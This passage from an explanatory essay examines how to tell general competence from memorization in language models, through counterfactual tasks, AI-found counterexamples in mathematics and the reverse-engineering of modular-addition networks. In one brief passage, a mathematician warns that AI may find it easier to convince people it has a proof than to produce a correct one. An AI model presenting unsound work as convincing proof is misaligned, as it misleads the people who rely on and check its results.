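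The probability of the answer matters as well as that of the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones, which were strings of words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. Only one sentence fits a coded message, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But if a model estimates the fit only roughly, several sentences will seem possible. If, by the model's estimate, the correct sentence fits three times as well as a rival but the rival is ten times as common, the rival scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training to predict text should make models behave as if they did this calculation, not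 that models actually carry it out.

A model that decodes a message into an ordinary English sentence may have worked out a few of the words and guessed the rest. Much of its success then comes from knowing English, so the correct answer is weaker evidence that it can decode. A message that decodes to a scrambled sentence is a better test, because the model can't guess the rest from a few words.

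McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them. They mostly used simple prompts and expected models to do better if allowed to write out their steps.

### Altered analogies, with people for comparison

Unlike the previous two studies, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and models on the same questions. It started from a finding by Webb, Holyoak and Lu that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy.

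One kind of problem uses strings of letters. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell printed a made-up alphabet above each problem. In an alphabet with *e* and *m* swapped, *abcd* changes to *abcm* and *ijkl* to *ijke*. Other alphabets had up to 20 letters out of order or consisted of symbols.

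On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while three GPT models did worse with altered alphabets, especially those made of symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right and GPT-4 got 45%. When tested, the models could usually name the next or previous letter of the new alphabet. On the hardest problems, people and models both did badly with every alphabet, so those problems are a poor test of flexibility.

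Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without running code. On that view, the models failed because they are poor at counting rather than at analogy. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to keep track of positions, but can easily look back at the printed alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell's other result is harder to explain by counting. They used digit matrices, in which the solver fills in the blank in a three-by-three grid, such as one with rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank. GPT-4 got 81% of these right and people got 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people scored 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's or people's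 scores, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the problem. A plausible explanation is that when the blank comes last, a model can simply continue the text, as it was trained to do.

People were more flexible than these models, which had to answer without any written reasoning. A model that could write out its steps might have done better.

### How far reasoning models have closed the gap

Reasoning models do far better on easy altered tasks than these earlier models did. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4 had formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words, but only 3% from the second letters. On the same two tasks, o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

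Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was again better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. With ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. It also wrote much more hidden reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right.

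Researchers have since used harder altered tasks. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts per problem. Similar accuracy on the first attempt sometimes came with very different shares of problems solved at least once, so a gap measured on single attempts can misrepresent what a model can produce.

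The best way to find out how much reasoning helps is to test the same model with reasoning on and off. *CTE-Bench* (2026) does this using software with altered behaviour that shows up only later. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 54.1% on the affected steps with reasoning off and 78.4% with it on. There were only 37 such steps, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a row, without tools. One frontier model was reliable up to 89 letters when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. But across 16 models, the symbols and separators accounted for only 6% of the variation, and differences between the models accounted for most of the rest. Turning on reasoning in the 77 models that had a reasoning mode made no difference to the median result, though the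 typical model wrote 224 times as much text.

Recent models also struggle to work out the distant consequences of a changed assumption. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six models but were still far from perfect. The task required long, open-ended answers, so some errors may have had nothing to do with the change. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separates the difficulty of following a change from the difficulty of making other inferences. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a stated change, but got less than half right when they first had to infer hidden facts from what the program had already done. They could follow the change itself, so the extra inference held them back.

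### Three readings of a gap

GPT-4 got 98% of two-digit sums right in base ten and 39% in base nine. A network with these scores may have no competence at adding, a competence limited to base ten, or a general competence that is hindered by a habit of working in base ten.

A network with no competence should also fail in base ten on sums that it can't have stored or guessed. GPT-4 failed a test of this kind on decoding, where its accuracy with a shift of 13 fell from 51% to 13% when the sentences became hard to guess. Its addition held up better in base ten, where it got 83.4% of four-digit sums right, compared with 14.6% in base 9. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and its training text is unlikely to have contained more than a small fraction of them. A procedure that works only in base ten therefore explains the results better than memorization, which Wu and colleagues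 infer from the slower decline in base ten.

This second reading gains support if the network does well on unseen base-ten sums but badly in base 9, even with worked examples and room to reason. It also helps to test people with the same instructions, because if they do equally well on both versions, the changed version isn't simply harder, at least for people. The results with the moved blank partly fit this pattern, though Lewis and Mitchell gave the models neither worked examples nor room to reason.

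A network's internal activations can also provide evidence. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, did worse at letter-string problems as the alphabet was shuffled more. If the model used one general concept of "next", its activations for the different alphabets should have been similar, and less so as the shuffling increased. The researchers didn't find this pattern, but they caution that differences between the prompts might explain why.

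If the third reading is right, a little help should raise accuracy a lot. When Wu and colleagues put one worked sum in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 rose from 60.2% to 97.3%. One example is hardly enough to teach addition in a new base, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed. In base 9, one example raised accuracy only to 48.1%, and sixteen raised it to 88.4%. The base 9 result is weaker evidence of a hidden competence, because sixteen examples may teach the model something new. In base 11, one example lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 25.7%, although sixteen raised it to 86.9%.

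Extra reasoning steps can serve the same purpose, as long as the weights stay the same. The improvement in DeepSeek V4-Flash is evidence that it already had an ability it didn't use when it answered immediately. The success of o1 is not evidence that GPT-4 had such an ability, because o1 was trained differently and may have learned it during that training.

Wrong answers are also informative. If a network often outputs 89 for 27 + 62 in base 9, it has probably added in base ten. Either a competence limited to base ten or a strong habit of using it would produce that error, while a network with no way of adding would more likely make scattered errors.

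How far a model's correct answers reflect general competence can vary from task to task. GPT-4 seems to have had a fairly general competence in base 8 and needed only a reminder, but its success with common ciphers relied heavily on guessing.

### The typist and the archer

On the second reading, the network has a competence that disappears when one rule changes. We readily credit people with competences like this, even if they can seem hardly worth the name. A skilled typist can copy a document she has never seen without looking at her hands. Her skill covers any text, but only on the usual keyboard. If someone rearranges the keys, she will type nonsense at her usual speed, or type correctly but very slowly. She knows that the keys have moved and can point to any letter, so she would pass a comprehension check. Nobody would conclude that she had never been able to type, or that she had memorized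 every document she ever copied.

Missing under water doesn't make someone a bad archer, because water slows the arrow and we judge archers by how they shoot in air. In Sosa's terms, the archer's skill is intact but the situation is wrong.

The typist is the better of the two comparisons for base 9, because rearranging the keys changes which movements are right, much as changing the base changes which answer is right. Water, by contrast, spoils a shot that would have been right on land.

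Both comparisons support crediting a network with its ordinary successes. If a network gets 89 for 27 + 62 by using a procedure that works for any sum in base ten, the answer is apt. Its failure in base 9 doesn't mean the earlier success was luck, just as the typist's trouble with the new keyboard doesn't mean her earlier pages were accurate by accident.

But the failure does count against broader claims. If the typist had said she could use any keyboard, failing on the rearranged one would prove her wrong. Similarly, failure in base 9 is evidence against the claim that a network understands *why* we carry at ten. Someone who understands that each column counts groups of ten should be able to work with groups of nine, given enough time. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse on the changed tasks in a hurry but could manage them with time to think, though they did not test this.

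### Restricting the claim after every failure

One can object that someone defending a competence can keep narrowing the claim after each failure. If the network fails in base 9, they can limit the claim to base 10, and if it fails on sums written in words, they can limit the claim to sums written in digits. Eventually the claim covers only the sums that the network gets right.

The solution, as with the range of sums, is to fix the conditions before the test. A defender may still propose a narrower claim after a failure, but has to test the narrower claim on new cases, because the results that suggested the restriction can't also confirm it.

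The restriction should also have a reason besides the results themselves. Two good reasons are that it matches how people will use the network, or that the network's training text makes success likely under those conditions. In the cipher experiment, for example, McCoy and colleagues identified the common shifts from web text, predicted that GPT-4 would do better on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 than on the others, and then tested all 25. If GPT-4 had succeeded with a shift of 2 and failed with a shift of 3, their prediction would have been wrong.

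One detail went against them. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in their sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from their sample, such as more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs its own test, for example on a model whose training text is public.

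## Testing with problems nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, no text contains its solution, so a network that solves it can't have stored the answer. Changing the rules of a familiar task doesn't give the same assurance, because the training text may mention the changed version. Solving an unsolved problem is therefore strong evidence against memorization, but it is much weaker evidence of a reliable ability, because the network may have succeeded once after failing hundreds of times.

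### Procedures from training and principles found on the spot

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish two kinds of understanding. *Crystallized* understanding is a procedure that training has fixed in the network's weights, such as a method for modular addition. It works for sums that were not in the training data, but it stops developing when training ends. *Fluid* understanding means finding an unfamiliar principle while working on a problem and applying it immediately. Psychologists similarly distinguish practised skill from the ability to solve new problems without much relevant learning. Beckmann and Queloz count both kinds as understanding, so a network that lacks the fluid kind may still understand addition.

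The main test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is that every blue pixel falls until it hits a red one. Each task has a different rule, so remembering earlier rules is little help.

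Beckmann and Queloz wrote that language models found these puzzles harder than people do, but this is no longer true of the first two versions of the test. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, AI systems have solved nearly all of both, largely thanks to software built around the models, so the models don't deserve all the credit. Training on similar puzzles may also have helped. A model trained on thousands of grid puzzles may acquire a crystallized skill at them, and solving a new one is then weaker evidence that it could find an unfamiliar kind of principle.

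The third version replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A player has to explore, discover what counts as winning, and use what it has learned on harder levels. People could solve every game. ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% at the launch in March. Some weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on games the foundation doesn't publish, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

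These scores are from the spring of 2026 and are a poor guide to later models. They also depend on how a model carries information from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two set-ups, one that passes on notes the model chose to keep and one that preserves its earlier reasoning. A model that works out a rule on one level and then loses it will do badly on the next, even if it is good at finding rules.

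### The unit distance conjecture

That same spring, an AI model settled one of the best-known questions in geometry. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős got more pairs from the grid by choosing a different distance as the unit. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, but only four at a distance of 1. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns all those pairs into unit distances. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like

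n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved them wrong. There is a fixed δ greater than zero such that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart. The amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 therefore does not shrink to zero. The model started with the points of a grid, which correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. It replaced these numbers with a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which far more pairs are one unit apart.

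In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and discussed the proof. One of them, Will Sawin, explains that people missed the idea because replacing the usual number system with any single larger one only gives Erdős's old bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had once looked for a counterexample in a related way and made no progress.

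OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems for testing the model. The model produced the mathematics of the proof in one attempt, and people improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The model had not given a value for δ. Sawin simplified the argument and showed that δ can be 0.014. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. This version has 14,831 lines and assumes only two older theorems without proving them.

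### The Jacobian conjecture

The next result, from July, is much easier to check. A polynomial map turns each point into another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The map's *Jacobian determinant* at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region there. If the determinant isn't zero, the map sends different points in a small enough region around that point to different places. The Jacobian conjecture, stated in its modern form in 1939, held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, and another polynomial map can undo it. This is true with one coordinate, because a graph with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line.

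Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map with three coordinates that breaks the rule. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with a short calculation.

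Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why the map was hard to find. The determinant of a map of this degree could contain about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must vanish, and the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each coordinate. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find it, but his argument doesn't rule out a clever search among maps of a special form in which most of the terms cancel automatically.

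Mathematicians soon found a reason why the map works, which Tao retells. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. Now fix the scale of the factors and require that the linear one share no root with the quadratic one. If the pair changes slightly, the roots stay apart, and we can still tell from the product which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible close to each pair but not overall, as a counterexample must be. The last step is to cut the space of pairs down to a piece that polynomials can reshape into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that one kind of cut achieves this, though he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

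We can't tell from the map alone whether Fable found it through this idea. In the announcement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the conjecture and Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. These thanks don't show how Alpöge and the model divided the work, or how much they tried before succeeding.

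The checking, by contrast, was quick and public. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that a Lean check was complete by the next morning. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently verified the map in Isabelle, another proof-checking system. Gao (2026) has since built on the result in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructing further examples from his own framework with Fable's help on the proofs.

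### The invariant subspace problem

In December, a Claude model answered a question about infinite-dimensional space. The question concerns linear operators, which are rules that rotate, stretch or otherwise transform a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every linear operator sends some line into itself, much as a spinning globe keeps the line through its poles in place. Mathematicians had long asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with a well-behaved notion of length and angle, sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

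An internal Claude model resolved the invariant subspace problem in the negative by building an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers read the proof, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check in which auditors rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers.

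The auditors also confirmed that the theorem proved in Lean is about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined. A model could have repeated one of those from its training text, and a proof checker would have accepted it as a correct proof of the older result.

### Problems whose answers are hard to check

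Success on these problems may not carry over to open problems whose answers are harder to recognize. Fable could check a candidate map with a page of algebra and discard it if it failed. Testing a new method of training neural networks requires training networks with it, which takes time and money, and the outcome may still be unclear. A model that has many ideas, most of them bad, will therefore do far better at finding the map than at inventing a better training method.

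The three mathematical results are also famous because they succeeded. If a tester set the training task in advance and reported the outcome whatever it was, a model could do badly on the task, and that would not be a reason to doubt the counterexamples.

### How a rare success becomes almost certain

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a particular problem each time it tries, and a perfect checker accepts correct solutions and rejects all others. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

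1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. For 500 attempts this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Anyone who sees only the accepted solution can't distinguish this model from one that solves the problem every time. But a user who asks the model once, without a checker, will get a wrong answer 99 times out of 100. The model, the checker and the budget for 500 attempts are together a reliable way to solve the problem, and the model by itself is not.

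Real attempts may not be independent, and the chance of success may vary from problem to problem. Rybin (2026) estimates in *On LLM Math Capabilities* that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in a single attempt. This could mean that it has a 0.4% chance on any problem, in which case there is about an 87% chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts at a problem would succeed. It could also mean that the model can solve only 0.4% of the problems, in which case repeated attempts at the rest would not help. Rybin thinks the second explanation is mostly right but wants more experiments.

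Results from an earlier generation of models support him. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs, 32 of them by GPT-5, on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Together they solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. If each run had had even a 3% chance on every problem, 127 runs should have solved about 98%. Some problems were evidently much harder for these models than others, and more attempts would have helped little with those.

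Testers can also make many attempts by giving a model many different problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best independent work by AI in mathematics has come from going through whole lists of open problems and solving some of them. A model that tries 500 problems once each, with a 1% chance of solving each, will solve about five. If its developers announce only those five, the model will look much more capable than it is.

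Imperfect checking makes matters worse. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs. If about five of 500 attempts are correct, the checker will also accept about five of the 495 bad ones, so about half the accepted proofs will be wrong. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. She adds that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have offered wrong proofs.

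To infer a reliable ability from a discovery, we therefore need to know how many problems the model tried, how often it tried each one, and what its failures looked like. We also need to know how much of the search happened within each attempt, whether people steered it, and how they checked the result. Some developers publish part of this information. After verifying the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem again with different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude needed two sessions and 31 million output tokens to reach a result about the Riemann zeta function. The employee who gave Claude the task was not a mathematician, so expert steering can't explain that success.

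Published costs can also leave out failed attempts. Rybin estimates from the length of the model's reasoning that the unit distance proof cost less than $100 in computing, but that covers only the successful attempt. If the model had needed 500 attempts of the same length, the total would have been up to $50,000.

A success can come from skill even when the success rate is low. An archer who hits a very distant target once in a hundred shots may owe that hit to skill, although she can't count on repeating it. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning about unit distances, reports that the model ran quickly through a wide range of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. If so, luck may have played a part in reaching the idea but much less in turning it into a proof. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything it computes, and whether the model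 can earn credit for such a rare success depends on what credit requires.

### Did the models only recombine known techniques?

Even if nobody had stored these answers, a sceptic can object that the models only combined existing ideas, which is a fair description of the unit distance proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that the tools were not new, although using them on this problem apparently was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agrees that the model invented nothing fundamentally new. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier papers, some of which the model's paper did not cite.

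Yet recombining techniques is different from retrieving an answer. The techniques had been available to experts for years, but nobody had seen that they applied here and made them fit together. Nobody had already thought of this proof, unlike the puns of Block's tape machine. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems, and know the relevant theory well.

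The objection does limit what the proof can establish. The proof is good evidence that the model can find a surprising use for known tools, but little evidence that it can invent a new theory. To measure this difference, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, proposes rating a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to try a sequence of number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the full set is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would have needed many more hints, because it drew on several ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

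Gowers also points out that an expert can replace a hint with trial and error. A hint that takes *k* bits to write down is one of 2ᵏ possibilities, so trying them all will find it. Since 2⁹ is 512, 500 attempts can replace a hint of almost nine bits, while replacing a 40-bit hint would take about a trillion. Repeated attempts with a checker can therefore produce proofs that need a short hint, but for proofs that need a long one, the model has to choose well among the possibilities. Gowers expects that AI will soon solve problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than they looked.

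Human discovery doesn't generally meet a stricter standard, since most published mathematics applies known methods to new questions. Shankar calls the model's proof very human, though extremely ingenious. Wood believes the same experts could have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. If it is an achievement when experts combine known ideas, we can't conclude that a model's success wasn't an achievement just because it combined known ideas too.

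People don't succeed reliably at famous problems either. Noga Alon thinks that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about unit distances, yet the question stayed open for 80 years. Nobody concludes that these mathematicians were incompetent, because we judge mathematicians mainly by the many lesser problems they solve. We should judge models the same way, by giving them a list of open problems fixed in advance and counting the failures as well as the successes.

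Mathematicians often also expect each other to explain why a result is true. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check the Jacobian map but would like to tell a story about it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes understanding a result as being able to regenerate it from its idea. A tester could check for this kind of understanding by asking the model for a related result that nobody has found. After the Jacobian counterexample, for instance, the tester could have asked for one with four coordinates, excluding the trivial answer of adding a fourth coordinate that the map leaves unchanged. Gao has since published maps with four coordinates, so a tester would now need a new question.

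## Reading the algorithm out of the weights: modular addition

Most of the tests so far judge a network by its answers. When a network is small enough, researchers can also work out from its weights how it produces those answers. The best-known example is addition modulo 113, where 55 + 71 = 13. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on this task and reconstructed how it adds.

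The network has one attention layer followed by one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It receives two numbers and an equals sign, each as a separate token. Nothing about the token for 55 indicates that 55 comes between 54 and 56, so the network has to learn even the order of the numbers from examples.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network first memorized the training pairs, and its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only much later. Some test pairs were training pairs in reverse order, such as 71 + 55 when the network had trained on 55 + 71, but about 70% were not, so stored answers can't explain the result.

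### The algorithm, step by step

The idea behind the algorithm is like adding hours on a clock. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are equally spaced around a circle, adding means moving further around it. Starting at 0, moving 55 places and then 71 more makes 126 places, which is one full turn of 113 plus 13. The full turn returns to 0, so the move ends at 13, the same result as subtracting 113 from 126.

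The network uses several circles at once, each with its own *frequency* k. On the circle with k = 14, each number sits 14 places further round than the number before it. The angle between neighbouring numbers is w = 2πk/113, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. The network converts the numbers a and b into their coordinates on each circle, which are cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for b.
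2. It combines these coordinates to get the position of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It compares this position with that of every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds the results from all the circles to get the logit for c.

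The second step requires multiplication, which ordinary layers of neurons don't do directly. The attention layer does some of it. The weight it gives each number and the information it copies both vary as waves around the circle, so applying the weight to the information multiplies two waves.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 14, 55 is 14 × 55 = 770 places from the start, which leaves 92 after six full turns. By the same calculation, 71 is at place 90. The two places add up to 182, which leaves 69 after one full turn. The number 13 is also at place 69, because 14 × 13 = 182, so its score on this circle is 1.

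The table shows the scores of four possible answers to 55 + 71. For simplicity, it weights the five circles equally, although the network weights them somewhat differently. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
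| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

One circle isn't enough in practice. With k = 14, the answer 21 is right next to 13 and scores 0.998, so a little noise could put it ahead. But with k = 35, it is almost opposite 13 and scores −0.99. Over all five circles, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and 110, which both score 2.59, or 2.41 less than the score for 13.

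### How well the evidence supports it

A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. The formula has only five adjustable weights to fit about 1.4 million logits (113 for each of 12,769 pairs), so such a close fit would be surprising if the network were doing something unrelated.

The intermediate steps fit too. For k = 14, the part of the MLP layer's output that should contain cos(w(a + b)) was close to 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The identity requires the two coefficients to have opposite signs and equal size, and their sizes are nearly equal. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of each neuron's variance. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the formula's values had no effect on accuracy.

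Nanda and colleagues then found that removing any of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. The loss was already tiny, so this improvement made no practical difference, but it shows that the rest of the logits contributed nothing useful. They also removed the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the MLP layer's output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network gets by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

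A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer, though. Leaving out k = 52 in the example above shrinks the lead of 13 over 29 from 2.41 to 0.76, but the answer is still 13. Ablation by itself would show only that the answers depend on these frequencies. The evidence here is much stronger because we can also predict from the algorithm what each frequency contributes to each logit, and those contributions are enough to produce the answers.

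In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn the inputs into the outputs.

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points, and each used three or four frequencies, though not the same ones. They also varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the modulus. Every network that generalized after training with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, used some version of the algorithm. The formula sometimes fit less closely. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, it explained only 64% of the variance in the logits.

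### The clock and the pizza

Other networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm above the *clock* and describe a rival, the *pizza*. The pizza also starts by placing the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock adds angles, while the pizza adds the points as vectors.

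An ordinary clock face shows why midpoints help. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 modulo 12. Their midpoints differ, but all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, and the areas around these lines look like slices of pizza. A network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line nearest to the midpoint.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the pizza's logits reflects this weakness:

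|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's formula. The first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, which also shrinks the correct answer's lead over the other answers.

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in transformers whose attention they had fixed so that it didn't vary with the input. Such a network can't use attention to multiply, but the pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute. They worked modulo 59, and because 59 is odd, no two numbers were exactly opposite on a circle, though some came close. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to a single circle and 91.4% with three. It got every sum right with all its circles, some of which compensated for the weaknesses of others. A clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

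Yip and colleagues later explained how the MLP layer completes the pizza. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the calculation they approximate is an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and adding the rectangles gives roughly the whole area. Yip and colleagues also found that the clock's formula fits the final logits of their pizza network better than the pizza's own formula does. Most of its neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite. A network can therefore be a mixture of the two algorithms.

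Not all networks arrange the numbers in clean circles, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict test for circles, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

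A clock network and a pizza network can both add every pair of numbers correctly, so you can't tell them apart by accuracy alone. Both use an algorithm that generalizes. But to predict how damage to part of the network will affect its answers, you have to know which algorithm it uses, because a damaged pizza network will fail mostly on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

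### One algorithm behind both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. In their account, the algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders.

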